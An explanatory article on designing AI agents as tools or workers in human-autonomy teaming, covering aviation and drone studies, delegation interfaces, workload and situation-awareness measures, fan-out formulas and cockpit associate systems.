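# AI agents as tools or as workers: design trade-offs in human-autonomy teaming

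## What does it mean for an AI agent to be a tool or a worker?

Human-autonomy teaming is joint work by people and highly automated agents, and also the name of the research field that studies it. An agent is software that can take in a situation, make plans and choose between them, whereas older automation followed fixed rules. The operator is the human who does or supervises the work. A designer can give an agent the role of a tool or a worker. A tool performs tasks only when a person assigns them. A worker is given the purpose of the whole job and acts toward it without waiting for instructions. ("Worker" here never means "employee".) Most of the research comes from aviation and drone control, where engineers have been building both kinds of system for decades.

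### One flight planner, three designs

Airliners rarely fly exactly as planned. When a storm moves, an airport closes or a passenger falls ill, the crew has to choose a new route, weighing safety, fuel, time and comfort. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) built a program for this task and tested three versions on 30 airline pilots, ten per version.

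In the first version, the pilot built a route by clicking navigation points on a map one at a time, and the computer filled in fuel, arrival time and recommended altitudes. The second version added a request function: the pilot set limits on turbulence and precipitation, and the computer found the shortest route within them. The third kept these features and also displayed an alternative route as soon as the computer detected a problem with the original. The program is a tool in the first two versions because it does nothing until the pilot asks, while the third version moves it toward the worker role.

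The design affected which routes the pilots chose. In one test case, a line of thunderstorms blocked a flight east from Portland, and all 30 pilots went around it to the north. Where the computer could produce a route, on request or unasked, nine in ten pilots took the computer's route, which passed fairly close to the storm. Of the ten who had to draw their own, only two chose that route and six stayed farther north. Thinking aloud, these pilots talked about what would happen if the storm moved farther than forecast. But in the next case, four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes went south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer, while nineteen of the twenty with computer-made routes went north.

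In the Portland case, having to build the route leg by leg made a difference because it forced pilots to look closely at the map near the storm. Whether the pilot asked for a route or the computer offered one made no visible difference, though groups of ten are too small to rule out a modest effect from offering a route unasked. The result is still a reason to distinguish how much of the job the machine does from who starts it.

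### The work system

The definitions of tool and worker used here come from Axel Schulte and colleagues at the Universität der Bundeswehr München, the German armed forces' university. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Schulte and Donath (2019) present a later version of their design method, aimed mainly at military missions with crewed and uncrewed vehicles. In this top-down method, the designer first states the purpose of the work, then decides which people and machines will do it.

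The analysis starts with the work objective, the mission or purpose that initiates and defines a piece of work. It usually comes from outside as an order. For an airline flight, the dispatch office provides the objective of taking particular passengers to a particular city. The flight uses supplies such as fuel and information such as clearances, and the result is a change in the world, here the passengers' location. Dispatching sits above the flight because it issues the objective and receives status reports, while air traffic control runs alongside with its own objective.

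A work system consists of the people, agents and equipment that together pursue one work objective. Its two parts are the worker and the tools. The worker, which every work system must have, understands the objective, pursues it on its own initiative, and breaks it down into tasks. The tools perform those tasks only when told to.

Two kinds of relationship connect the parts. In a hierarchical relationship, one party assigns tasks and the other carries them out. In a heterarchical relationship, two parties cooperate on the same objective without one merely taking orders from the other, as the two pilots of an airliner do. The Munich diagrams use green arrows for hierarchical relationships and blue connectors for heterarchical ones, drawn between symbols for humans, agents and conventional automation. The relationship between a worker and its tools is always hierarchical. Heilemann, Lindner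 and Schulte (2021) explain in *Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation* that heterarchical relationships can exist only inside one of the two parts, either between a human and an agent who share the worker role or among several agents that are all tools, such as drones coordinating with each other.

An agent in the tool role is drawn with a green arrow pointing to it. Another green arrow may point from the agent down to an autopilot or a camera. An agent in the worker role is drawn beside the human, joined by a blue connector, and the human keeps the green arrow to the tools.

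The engineering that lets an agent "know" an objective is fairly modest. Strenzke and Schulte, in *The MMP*, describe an assistant for a helicopter commander who carries troops to a landing zone and directs three drones that scout the way. The assistant holds the mission order in machine-readable form: the preferred landing zone, the hours when each flight corridor is open, and where every aircraft must end up. It also has a cost function, which adds up risk to the crew, risk to the aircraft, departures from the order, and length of flight.

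Two copies of the same planning program run at once. One keeps the tasks the commander has already entered and fills in whatever is missing. The other ignores those entries and computes the best plan it can find from the mission order alone. The assistant compares the two plans to help it decide whether to speak up. It "knows the objective" in the sense that the second copy gives it a standard for the job that does not depend on the commander's instructions. The drones have no such standard, so they work through their list, though they can insert a mandatory step that the commander forgot.

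### What each design is for

Schulte and colleagues saw two trends in how engineers had used capable agents over the previous decade or two. The first produced what are usually called autonomous systems, which carry out assigned tasks with as little human intervention as possible. The aim is to let fewer people control more machines. One pilot might fly an aircraft that used to need two, or one operator might direct several drones instead of one. An agent that takes over a crew member's tasks in this way is in the tool role. Its value depends on delegation, which means giving it a task and some authority over how to do it.

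The second trend produced decision-support, assistant and associate systems. An associate system watches both the situation and the operator, and steps in when help is needed. In all of these systems, the human does most of the work and the agent tries to prevent errors. The trend is partly a reaction to the first one. As automation took over more, researchers found that operators lost track of events, trusted the machine too readily and let their own skills decay. One proposed remedy was to add a second agent on the human's side of the system. *Operator/Pilot Assistance*, from Universität der Bundeswehr München, compares such a system to a digital crew member that holds back while the mission is going well. It intervenes more strongly as urgency rises, so that the pilot stays actively involved.

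The two designs therefore solve different problems, and someone who wants the first benefit may soon need the second. Single-pilot airliners are an example, because removing one pilot also removes the person who would catch the other's mistakes. In the summer of 2025, the German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2025) tested a cockpit display for this kind of flying with 19 commercial pilots. The display shows which tasks are pending and whether the pilot or the assistance systems should handle each one, and it can assign them automatically. The Munich scheme has no place for a machine that gives a human orders, so automatic assignment fits it awkwardly unless the assignment is a proposal that the pilot can turn down.

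### Independence is not the difference

In practice, the agent in the tool role is usually the more independent of the two, even though "tool" suggests something passive and "worker" suggests something that works alone. A drone with orders to scout a valley plans its own path, flies it and handles surprises, perhaps for a long time without any contact. The helicopter assistant stays silent for much of the mission, and when it does act, it often only warns or proposes. The drone has wide freedom in how it does a task but does not choose which task comes next, while the assistant is closer to the reverse.

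Heilemann and colleagues also describe an exception to that pattern, a design in which agents aboard several drones join a human pilot as fellow workers. They rate it as both the highest level of autonomy and the strongest form of human-agent teaming.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "autonomy". The Munich group once defined it as the authority to set one's own work objective, and held that only humans should have that authority, for ethical and other reasons. By that definition, neither the drone nor the assistant is autonomous.

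The same view underlies two limits on the worker role. A work system must always include a human worker, so an agent can join that person but cannot replace them. The agent also may not define or question the work objective, so the final decision stays with the human. The designers set both rules without experimental evidence. The second rule makes the worker role narrower for an agent than for a person. A human copilot can say that a flight should not go ahead, whereas an agent can object that the plan will not achieve the mission, but not that the mission is a bad idea.

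Under the first limit, an agent that carries out an order with no human working beside it on the job is a tool of whoever gave the order, however broad the order was. This holds even if the order looks like an objective from the agent's position. "Take these passengers to San Antonio", for example, is one task among many for the dispatcher but the whole objective for the crew. People never count as tools. A human subordinate belongs to a separate piece of work with its own objective.

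### Telling the roles apart

An AI agent is usually a tool if the human alone knows the work objective, splits it into tasks, and starts actions, and a worker if the agent shares in all three.

Product labels are a poor guide to whether an agent is a tool or a worker. In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues tested a NASA ground station from which one person follows up to 30 airliners. When a flight has to divert, for example because a passenger is critically ill, the operator picks one of 13 prepared "plays". A planner then ranks the possible airports, using weights that suit the emergency. In the version with teaming features, the operator can see the weights, change them and run the ranking again, and an on-screen checklist marks which steps belong to the human and which to the automation. The four dispatchers and two pilots who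 tried it all preferred it to the version without those features. But the planner runs only when the operator calls it up, so by the three questions it is a tool, even though it explains its rankings and lets the operator correct them.

| System | Who knows the objective? | Who splits it into tasks? | Who starts an action? | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight planner, hand-drawn or on request | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot | Tool |
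| Flight planner, automatic offers | Pilot; the computer has a destination and default weather limits | Pilot | Pilot or computer | In between |
| Scouting drones | Commander | Commander; drones add forgotten steps | Commander | Tool |
| Helicopter mission assistant | Commander and assistant | Commander and assistant | Commander or assistant | Worker |
| NASA diversion planner | Operator | Operator, with plays that the designers prepared | Operator | Tool |

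The automatic flight planner shows why the third question is not enough. It acts without being asked, as a smoke alarm does, but it has only a destination and a rule to avoid turbulence and rain to represent the pilot's purpose. It treats the weather forecast as certain, and it cannot assess whether a detour is worth the fuel to this airline on this day. The answers are often mixed like this for real systems, and some systems combine the roles on purpose. Heilemann and colleagues built a planner that mostly takes delegated tasks from a fighter pilot but also helps with planning on its own initiative.

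### Stages and levels of automation

An older way to describe automation is by how much the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. A designer can automate each stage to a different level. The best-known scale of levels, published by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978, has ten steps. At the bottom, the computer offers no help. In the middle, it suggests an action and carries it out if the human approves or, slightly higher on the scale, unless the human vetoes it in time. At the top, it decides and acts without regard to the human. Later researchers often combine stage and level into a single degree of automation, which rises as the machine gains authority and works at later stages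 of the task. Critics object that a single scale makes it look as if more automation must mean less human control, and as if full automation is the goal. The scale also doesn't determine whether an agent is a tool or a worker. The on-request and automatic versions of the flight planner do about the same share of the work, because both find a route and leave the choice to the pilot, but they differ in who starts the search. Parasuraman and colleagues stressed that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing it, so a designer also has to consider its effects on the person. Two of those effects, workload and situation awareness, come up in nearly every comparison of tools and workers.

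### Workload

Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person's limited mental resources. *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* (Hart and Staveland, 1988) defines it as the cost to a human operator of reaching a particular level of performance. On this view, workload depends on the task, the circumstances, and the operator's skill and perceptions, so the same storm may be routine for one pilot and exhausting for another. An agent in the tool role directly reduces the number of things a person has to do, but it may not reduce their workload, because instructing and checking the agent also take effort.

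The usual measure is the questionnaire that Hart and Staveland developed, the NASA Task Load Index or NASA-TLX. They collected ratings of ten possible factors in 16 experiments and settled on six scales. People rate a task on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance (where a high score means they did badly), effort and frustration. Each person also goes through all 15 possible pairs of the six and picks, in each pair, the one that matters more to workload. The number of times a scale wins is its weight, from 0 to 5. With ratings *r* from 0 to 100 and weights *w*, the overall score is

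(*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15.

Suppose a drone operator gives ratings of 80, 10, 70, 40, 60 and 30, in the order above, with weights of 5, 0, 4, 2, 3 and 1. The weighted score is about 65. A plain average of the same ratings is about 48, mainly because it counts physical demand, which hardly matters at a desk, as much as mental demand. Researchers who skip the weighting to save time can therefore get quite different scores. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) compared weighted and unweighted versions in an online study and concluded that the full version gives more insight while placing a reasonable burden on participants.

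A workload score of 65 means little by itself because, as Hart and Staveland pointed out, workload has no physical unit, no clear zero and no true value to check a rating against. People also rate from whatever they happen to remember. But Hart and Staveland found that people who disagree about the numbers still rank tasks in much the same order. The index is therefore fairly good for comparing two designs on the same job, but poor for comparing a cockpit in one experiment with a control room in another.

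### Situation awareness

The engineer Mica Endsley defined situation awareness as perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. In the Portland case, a pilot has to notice storm clouds that reach 37,000 feet, understand that an aircraft limited to 33,000 feet cannot fly over them, and anticipate that the gap now open between two storm cells will have closed by the time the aircraft arrives. A pilot can manage the first step and fail at the third. Some researchers doubt that the mind works in such separate steps, and regard the term as a loose label for many different mental activities.

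Self-ratings of awareness are flawed because people do not know what they have missed, and their ratings tend to follow how well the task went. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) avoids this by testing people instead. The experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, asks about the current situation, such as where the other aircraft are or which one will need attention next, and checks the answers against the simulator's record. The questions come from an earlier analysis of what the job requires a person to know. The method detects losses of awareness that operators may not notice. For example, experienced air traffic controllers can report a smaller share of their aircraft as traffic grows.

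Freezing the action interrupts the work it is meant to measure, and people may not return to the task in the same frame of mind, according to the online guide *situation awareness*. It is also largely limited to simulators, since nobody can pause a real flight. The alternative is to question operators while they work. This can be done outside a simulator, but each question takes up some of the attention the experimenter is trying to measure.

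## How does a person hand work to an agent in the tool role?

An agent in the tool role waits for a task, so its usefulness depends heavily on how well a person can tell it what to do. In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller models this step on how managers delegate to people. The manager stays responsible for the result, and saves little effort unless the subordinate makes some of the decisions. The manager also has to know the subordinate's limits, and either assign tasks within them or give more detailed instructions for tasks near them.

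The operator and the agent need the same vocabulary for tasks. The order "Scout the valley" works only if the operator and the drone agree on what scouting includes. *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) therefore argues that delegation requires a shared hierarchical task model. This is a tree in which every task breaks down into smaller tasks, ending in actions the machine can perform directly. The operator can give an order at any level of the tree.

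### Goals, plans, constraints and values

Miller distinguishes five kinds of instruction, which an operator can combine. For a scouting drone they might look like this:

| Instruction | Example | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Find out whether the landing zone is clear | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it cannot |
| Plan | Fly to points A, B and C and photograph each | Follow the steps whatever the outcome, or report that it cannot |
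| Constraint | Stay out of the eastern valley | Avoid this, or report that it cannot |
| Stipulation | Include one pass from the north | Fit this into whatever else it does, or report that it cannot |
| Policy | Staying hidden matters more than saving fuel | Choose the course of action that scores best |

Suppose that low cloud covers point B. A drone with a plan flies there anyway and photographs only cloud. The operator knew exactly where it would go, but one unexpected condition was enough to make the plan fail. A drone with a goal may drop below the cloud or approach from another side, so it is more likely to bring back an answer. But the operator can't predict its route, and it may pass low over a village that the operator would have avoided. A constraint would prevent that if the operator thinks of the village beforehand. The same choice comes up in software, where a person can ask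 a coding agent to make a program faster or tell it which functions to rewrite.

A plan therefore suits a job when surprises are rare, when failure would do little harm, or when the operator must know what the machine will do. If the result matters more than how the machine achieves it, a goal is more suitable.

Supervisors can use policies when they have to give instructions long before they know the circumstances. Miller and his colleagues built a policy system to share out scarce bandwidth on a battlefield network. A commander writes rules that give each type of request an importance between 0 and 1. One rule might give any request for weather information 0.2, while a narrower rule gives 0.8 to weather requests that come from a reconnaissance task and use a particular satellite. The system checks the rules from the most specific to the most general and applies the first one that fits.

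Higher commanders can add their own rules and decide how to combine them with those below. In one illustration, the immediate commander gives a request 0.9. The next commander up gives it 0.5 and overrules the first. The top commander gives it 0.7 and averages that with the 0.5, so the request ends up at 0.6. The network can then rank thousands of requests that no commander has seen, but a request may wait longer than the immediate commander expected.

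### How large a task, and how much authority

An operator can hand over a large task or a small one. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) gives the example of a business trip. A traveller can tell an assistant "Get me to LAX on Monday", or specify the booking site, a non-stop flight, a car and a hotel. The shorter instruction saves the traveller effort because the assistant makes more of the decisions.

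The drone equivalent is an order to fly over a target and photograph it. The subtasks are launching the aircraft, flying to the target, and taking the pictures, and the flight can be divided further into legs between waypoints. An operator can order the whole mission, give the subtasks one at a time, or enter each waypoint. Larger orders make mistakes harder to notice. An operator who enters waypoints will probably notice one on the wrong side of a hill, while an operator who ordered the whole mission may not find out until the pictures arrive.

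An agent's authority is separate from the size of its task. An assistant arranging a whole trip might still have to ask before paying for anything. Authority also covers resources, so an assistant who can spend $5,000 without asking has more freedom than one who needs permission above $100, even if both are arranging the same trip.

Miller lists seven degrees of authority over a task. With the first, full authority, the agent acts without having to report, and with the second, it must tell the supervisor what it did. With the third, the supervisor can override the agent, and with the fourth, the supervisor must approve its plan before it acts. With the fifth, the agent only makes a recommendation, and the supervisor decides who will carry it out. With the sixth, the human plans and the agent comments on the plan. This is close to the worker role, except that the agent watches only the task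 it was told to watch. With the seventh, the agent has no authority, meaning the supervisor has not delegated the task.

The agent's degree of autonomy can vary within a single order. A drone system might need approval for which aircraft it sends, decide on its own how to fly to the target, and only recommend when to take the picture. An override is the least dependable of these safeguards, because it works only if the human notices the problem in time. Miller also warns that stepping in partway through may destabilise the system.

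### Four degrees of authority, tested

*Teammates Instead of Tools* (*Frontiers in Robotics and AI*, 2022), a study by the company Aptima, Florida Tech and the US Air Force Research Laboratory, compared several of these degrees. Its 41 participants averaged 24 years old, and more than half had never used a drone. Each supervised four simulated drones through four five-minute missions. The drones flew themselves and photographed soldiers. The participant had to make sure each soldier had the right label (friendly, enemy or neutral) and then choose a route without enemies for a supply convoy.

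The drones did the flying and searching in every mission. Only their authority over the labels changed:

- **Manual:** the participant labelled every target.
- **Advice:** the drone suggested a label, and the participant selected one and confirmed it.
- **Consent:** the drone selected the label in the menu, and the participant confirmed or changed it.
- **Veto:** the drone selected and confirmed the label, and the participant could review and correct it afterwards.

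The drones were designed to make mistakes. In each mission they missed two targets, and in all but the manual version they also mislabelled two, which made them about 92% reliable at each job. Participants knew to expect errors about one time in ten.

With consent and veto, participants got more labels right and reported less workload and stress than with manual labelling or advice. Advice brought no significant improvement over manual labelling, even though the drone was doing an additional job. Participants explained that with advice they still had to study each picture and enter the answer themselves. Consent differed from advice mainly in that the menu already showed the drone's answer, and that small change was enough to reduce workload.

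The good score for veto is partly due to the drones, because a participant who did nothing would still have had about 92% of the labels right on the targets that the drones found. The planted mistakes are a better test of what the human added, and participants did worst on them with veto. They left more wrong labels uncorrected than with advice or consent, and found fewer of the overlooked targets than in any other version. With consent, they did well on both the labels and the planted mistakes.

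Too few participants chose a wrong route for the convoy to rank the designs: four after the manual mission, none after advice, one after consent and two after veto. The researchers found no significant difference in trust, but that finding deserves less weight because they had removed six people with extreme trust scores from the data. The missions lasted five minutes and the participants were beginners, so the results don't show how an experienced operator would treat the veto version six hours into a shift.

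### When the communication link drops

A drone that needs an operator's consent cannot act when it loses radio contact. Some machines are designed for a person to watch and steer them at all times, so when the link fails they have to stop or fall back on a safe routine such as circling or flying home. Others can carry on because the operator gave them broader instructions before launch, such as a backup plan for each likely problem or a policy for unlikely ones. This reduces the operator's work while contact is lost but adds planning beforehand. When contact returns, the operator may not know what the drone has been doing.

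Waiting for instructions can also be dangerous. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) point out that an underwater vehicle has to surface to communicate, and that a long wait at the surface can be extremely hazardous.

Distance has a similar effect even when the link works. An operator who sees the scene late, or through one narrow camera, may have less information about it than the machine has. In that case, giving the machine a goal could well work better than giving it a detailed plan.

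### The trade-off

Miller and Parasuraman summarise these choices as a triangle with workload, unpredictability and competence at its corners. Competence here means how well the people and machines together can do the job under the conditions they expect to meet. Any given level of competence requires a certain number of decisions. Workload rises if the operator makes them, but if the agent does, the operator can no longer foresee everything that will happen. An operator who enters ten waypoints accepts more work in return for predictability, while entering a single goal takes less work but leaves more of the agent's behaviour uncertain. Most real designs fall between these two.

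Good design can sometimes reduce both the operator's workload and the agent's unpredictability, which Miller and Parasuraman picture as a triangle of lower height. One way is to use a procedure that operator and machine both know well, because the operator can name it in a second and already knows roughly what will follow. Another is to display the agent's intended route, which removes much of the surprise and takes only a glance to check. A designer can also accept less competence. For example, a drone that flies only in clear weather needs fewer instructions and can surprise its operator in fewer ways.

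The triangle has no units, so nobody can use it to calculate how much unpredictability comes with each minute saved. It is more useful for checking proposals to cut an operator's workload. If the operator makes fewer decisions, someone or something else must make the rest. This is usually the agent, and the operator then can't know exactly what it will decide.

### Calling a play

Playbook, an interface that Miller and his colleagues developed, takes its name from team sports. A coach calls a play by name, and the players know their parts but adapt to what the opponents do. The general approach, in which an operator gives a drone tasks instead of steering commands, is also called task-based guidance. The scouting drones in the Munich helicopter project work this way.

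One prototype planned missions for uncrewed combat aircraft. The operator started by choosing one of three mission types, such as "Airfield Denial", which aims to stop an enemy from using an airfield. The software could not determine the mission's locations, so the operator marked four places on a map: the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point.

The planner then draws on the task model, which defines an airfield denial mission as flying in, attacking and flying out, with an attack on air defences before or during the main attack if needed. The operator can leave all of this to the planner or open any part of it. Opening the inbound flight, for instance, brings up a template in which the aircraft take off and then fly to one or more locations, either in formation or spread out. The operator might require a formation and a particular aircraft, leave the rest to the planner,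 and press "Finish Plan".

The planner fills in whatever is missing, within the limits the operator set. If no workable plan exists, perhaps because the target is too far for the fuel on board, the planner reports this. During the mission, a separate component makes small adjustments. An operator can produce a complete plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections, or can keep going down the tree and specify nearly every step.

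The operator therefore decides how detailed each instruction should be, instead of the designer fixing the level of detail in advance. An operator who trusts the planner to choose routes but not to time an attack can set the timing and leave the routes to the planner.

The prototype could plan missions only before take-off, and operators could not yet build a new play from scratch. Giving orders to aircraft already in flight is harder because the planner has to take the current situation into account. For example, a drone that is circling nearby does not need to take off. When Miller described the system, his group had not yet rigorously tested whether people performed better with it. He conceded that delegating to a poorly trained subordinate can create more work than it saves.

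### RoboFlag

The first tests with people used a simple form of Playbook in a simulated game of capture the flag called RoboFlag. In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005), each participant supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. Depending on the version, participants could call automated plays, direct robots from waypoint to waypoint, or do both.

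In the first of three experiments, participants could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. The delegation interface helped them win more often and finish sooner. The second experiment compared kinds of control, and participants did best when they could switch freely between plays and waypoints. Their workload rose slightly, presumably because they also had to decide when to take over a robot.

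The third experiment tested eight interfaces that differed in how abstract an order could be and in whether a play could go to a single robot or to several at once. The flexible interfaces outperformed the restricted ones with four robots, but not with eight.

Earlier work supports the result for smaller teams. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) found that operators did better when they could both change the goal of the whole task and command individual robots. The advantage probably disappeared at eight robots because operators had no time to correct individual robots' paths.

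### How many machines can one person run?

The standard estimate is called fan-out, and it comes from Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). It needs two numbers. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to bring it back up. Then

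fan-out = NT / IT + 1.

If a drone can work alone for six minutes and takes two minutes to instruct, fan-out is 6/2 + 1 = 4. The operator instructs the first drone, which is the "plus one", and then has time to instruct three others in the six minutes before the first needs help again.

Designers of drone interfaces still use the measure. *FleetScape* (2026), which describes a mixed-reality display for controlling drone fleets, cites a version based on how long each drone stays active instead of how long an operator can neglect it. Olsen and Wood worked out that version in *Fan-out* and showed how to measure it.

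Neglect time depends heavily on the kind of order. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) had 40 students guide simulated robots through mazes by using a joystick, telling the robot what to do at the next junction, or giving it a list of waypoints. The students also had to turn away from the robot to do arithmetic or manage a second robot. After 30 seconds without attention, a robot with a list of waypoints was still performing at about 40% of its capacity in a typical maze. With the other two methods, performance had fallen to zero or close to it.

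In a real building, waypoints lost part of their advantage. The robot's estimate of its position was imprecise, so it sometimes misplaced the points people had marked on the map. The robot performed better there with junction-by-junction orders while someone was paying attention, but its performance still declined faster once they stopped.

A longer neglect time is not always an improvement. As Olsen and Goodrich note, an engineer can increase it just by slowing the robot down, since a slower robot takes longer to get stuck. They also imagine a robot that takes orders in formal logic. It might run for a long time on one order, but the order could take so long to write that the operator would have less free time than before.

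#### Why the formula overestimates

In the example with four drones, the operator never pauses, and each drone needs help at exactly the moment when the operator becomes free. Real machines are less considerate. Cummings and Mitchell point out that people can solve only one complex problem at a time, so when two drones need help together, one has to wait. A drone also waits if the operator has not noticed that anything is wrong, which can last from seconds to minutes. They add both delays to the formula as wait time (WT):

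fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

If the average drone in the example spends one minute in the queue and another minute unnoticed, fan-out becomes 6/(2 + 2) + 1 = 2.5, so the operator can manage two drones instead of four.

Once the operator turns to a drone, there is a further delay while they work out where it is and what it was doing. Crandall and colleagues found that a robot's performance can keep falling during this delay. The corrected formula counts the delay as part of interaction time, so a designer who measures only the time spent entering commands will underestimate interaction time and overestimate fan-out.

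Cummings and Mitchell estimated the effect of the waits using a simulation in which each operator supervised four aircraft on a mission against enemy air defences. Including the waits cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and lost situation awareness caused most of the delay. Even in a highly automated version, where the operator mainly handled exceptions, the prediction fell by 36%. Because there were always four aircraft, these figures compare two calculations and do not show how operators would have coped with larger or smaller fleets. The corrected formula is still meant as an upper limit.

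Fatigue and overload lower the limit further. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, each drone takes up two minutes in every eight, or 25% of the operator's time. Three drones would take up 75%, so the 70% limit also allows only two drones.

The operator's opinion of the machine is another source of error. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates how long a robot can work alone from how long the operator thinks it can. A nervous operator checks too early and wastes attention, while an overconfident one leaves a robot stuck. In the study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could manage. The paper's own model predicts that the shortfall grows as the operator's estimate moves further from the robot's real ability. Training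 that teaches operators how long they can safely look away could therefore raise fan-out without any change to the robot.

#### Machines that work as a group

The formula assumes that each machine has its own job and needs its own instructions, so it may underestimate performance when machines can stand in for one another. Crandall and colleagues asked 24 people to run three robots that had to collect goals in a maze. In complex mazes with simple controls, people finished much faster than predicted. They stationed the robots in different areas and waited for a goal to appear near one of them, which let them ignore the others for a while.

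An operator can also give one order to a whole group. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes a military robot swarm, explains that the operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots if each needs its own command. A shared command spreads the interaction time over all of them. If a two-minute order covers four of the drones in the example, each takes up only half a minute, and fan-out rises from 4 to 6/0.5 + 1 = 13. That figure holds only while the drones can share orders. If one breaks down or meets something unexpected, it needs the operator's individual attention again, and the other twelve have to wait.

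## How does an agent in the worker role decide when and how to help?

If a busy helicopter commander forgets to send a drone ahead, the drone waits. An agent in the worker role can catch this mistake because it knows the work objective. It must then judge whether the crew needs help, how much, and whether interrupting would do more harm than good. Engineers have been trying to automate that judgement since the 1980s, mainly for military cockpits.

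### The first associate systems

In the mid-1980s, the US Air Force and the military research agency DARPA launched Pilot's Associate, a programme to help lone fighter pilots cope with more information than one person can absorb. *Pilot's Associate* (Banks and Lizza, 1991) describes the design as five cooperating programs. One assessed the situation outside the aircraft, another assessed the aircraft's own systems, two made plans, and the fifth handled communication with the pilot. Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas each received about $40 million to build a version, and by 1991 both had demonstrated theirs on a full simulated mission.

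According to *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition* (Miller and Dorneich, 2006), the designers chose the word "associate" over "assistant", "coach" and "drone" because they wanted a machine that shared the pilot's goals and was competent enough to start actions itself, or even to interrupt. They also wanted the pilot to authorise those actions whenever feasible. The pilot could do this before the mission for help that there would be no time to approve in combat.

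More than 15 large programmes in at least five countries took up the idea, at a total cost that Miller and Dorneich conservatively estimate at $240 million. In Germany, Reiner Onken and his colleagues built CASSY, a cockpit assistant for flights under instrument rules. Cockpit assistants of this kind infer the pilot's plan, check the pilot's actions against it, and point out or correct errors. Schulte continues this line of work in Munich.

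According to Miller and Dorneich, the most widely deployed associate system was Microsoft's Office Assistant, the animated paper clip that offered unrequested help with documents. Its developers had little or no contact with the cockpit researchers but arrived at similar goals and many of the same methods. The assistant became the public's best-known example of a machine that offers help at the wrong moment.

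### The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate

In the 1990s, the US Army spent about $80 million on an associate for two-pilot attack and scout helicopters. The programme ended with more than 90 test flights in a modified Apache. In *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (1999), Miller and Boeing's Matthew Hannen explain how the system worked and what pilots thought of it.

The helicopter already had advanced sensors, radios and targeting aids, but each did one job regardless of the crew's goal. The associate added a network of all the tasks the crew might perform, and someone adapted it to the mission plan before take-off. Each task had conditions for starting and finishing, which could be outside events or the pilots' actions, so the associate could keep a running list of what the crew was doing and what should come next.

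That list was correct only while the crew followed the plan. A component called the Crew Intent Estimator checked for departures from the plan by comparing the crew's actions with templates of typical behaviour. For example, no sensor on the helicopter could detect rifle fire from the ground, but if the pilots suddenly swerved, swung a weapon round and made a radio call, the estimator inferred that they had met an enemy and added the task "Actions on Contact" to the list.

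The associate then rearranged the cockpit displays to suit the new task. It replaced route markings on the map with threat symbols, zoomed in on the area around the enemy, and moved pop-up windows that would have covered something important. If the crew decided to attack, it could replace the copilot's flight display with a weapons page.

A wrong guess about intent would make all of these changes unhelpful, so the designers let the pilots see and correct the guess. Four small illuminated buttons on each instrument panel showed the current mission phase and the most important task for each of the pilot, the copilot and the associate. A pilot who disagreed could press a button and enter a different task.

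#### What the pilots said

In early 1998, four two-person crews tested the system in Boeing's full-mission simulator, after about 11 hours of simulator training and 14 hours of classroom training. Each crew flew shorter exercises and four missions of 60 to 90 minutes. They flew two of the four missions with the associate and the other two with the same advanced equipment but no associate.

The pilots' average workload score on the NASA-TLX was 46 with the associate and 57 without it, a statistically significant difference. On a five-point scale, they also rated their own mission effectiveness about half a point higher with the associate. They could switch off any of its display functions, but all eight pilots left them all on.

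The pilots accepted the associate even though it made mistakes. They reported that it "frequently" recognised contact with the enemy when it should (4.15 out of 5), but that it sometimes announced contact when they meant to fly past the threat (2.40, between "seldom" and "now and then"). They overrode its changes to the displays about as rarely. Miller suggests that they tolerated the errors because the associate was highly predictable and because the four buttons let them see what it had inferred. They rated those buttons as being of considerable use.

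These results cover only part of the design. The intent estimator worked for a single task, "Actions on Contact", and the developers ran out of time and money before they could add task allocation, in which the associate decides whether a pilot or the machine should do a job. The trial is decent evidence that pilots like a cockpit that rearranges itself around their tasks, but it doesn't show how they would react to an associate that takes work away from them.

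### Rules of restraint

Onken and Schulte wrote a set of rules for that harder case. While the crew is coping, the associate leaves them alone. When they are not, it has three options, in this order:

1. If the crew's attention is not on the most important task, direct it there.
2. If they still have too much to do, change the situation into one they can manage.
3. If they cannot do the task at all and failure would cost too much, take it over.

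This is a form of adaptive automation, which changes how much it does according to the situation or the operator's state. Unlike in delegation, the agent chooses how much to do, but only from an ordered set of levels fixed by its designers.

Each step up the ladder leaves the pilot with less of the task. The pilot still does all of it after a reminder, part of it after a simplification, and none of it after a takeover. The associate may therefore only point out a problem, even when it has a complete solution ready. This can take a few seconds longer, and the pilot's solution may be worse, but the pilot stays involved in the work and is less likely to lose track of it.

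The rules are easy to state but hard to program, because "the most important task", "too much to do" and "cost too much" have to become quantities or yes-or-no tests that a computer can evaluate during a flight.

### From rules to an algorithm

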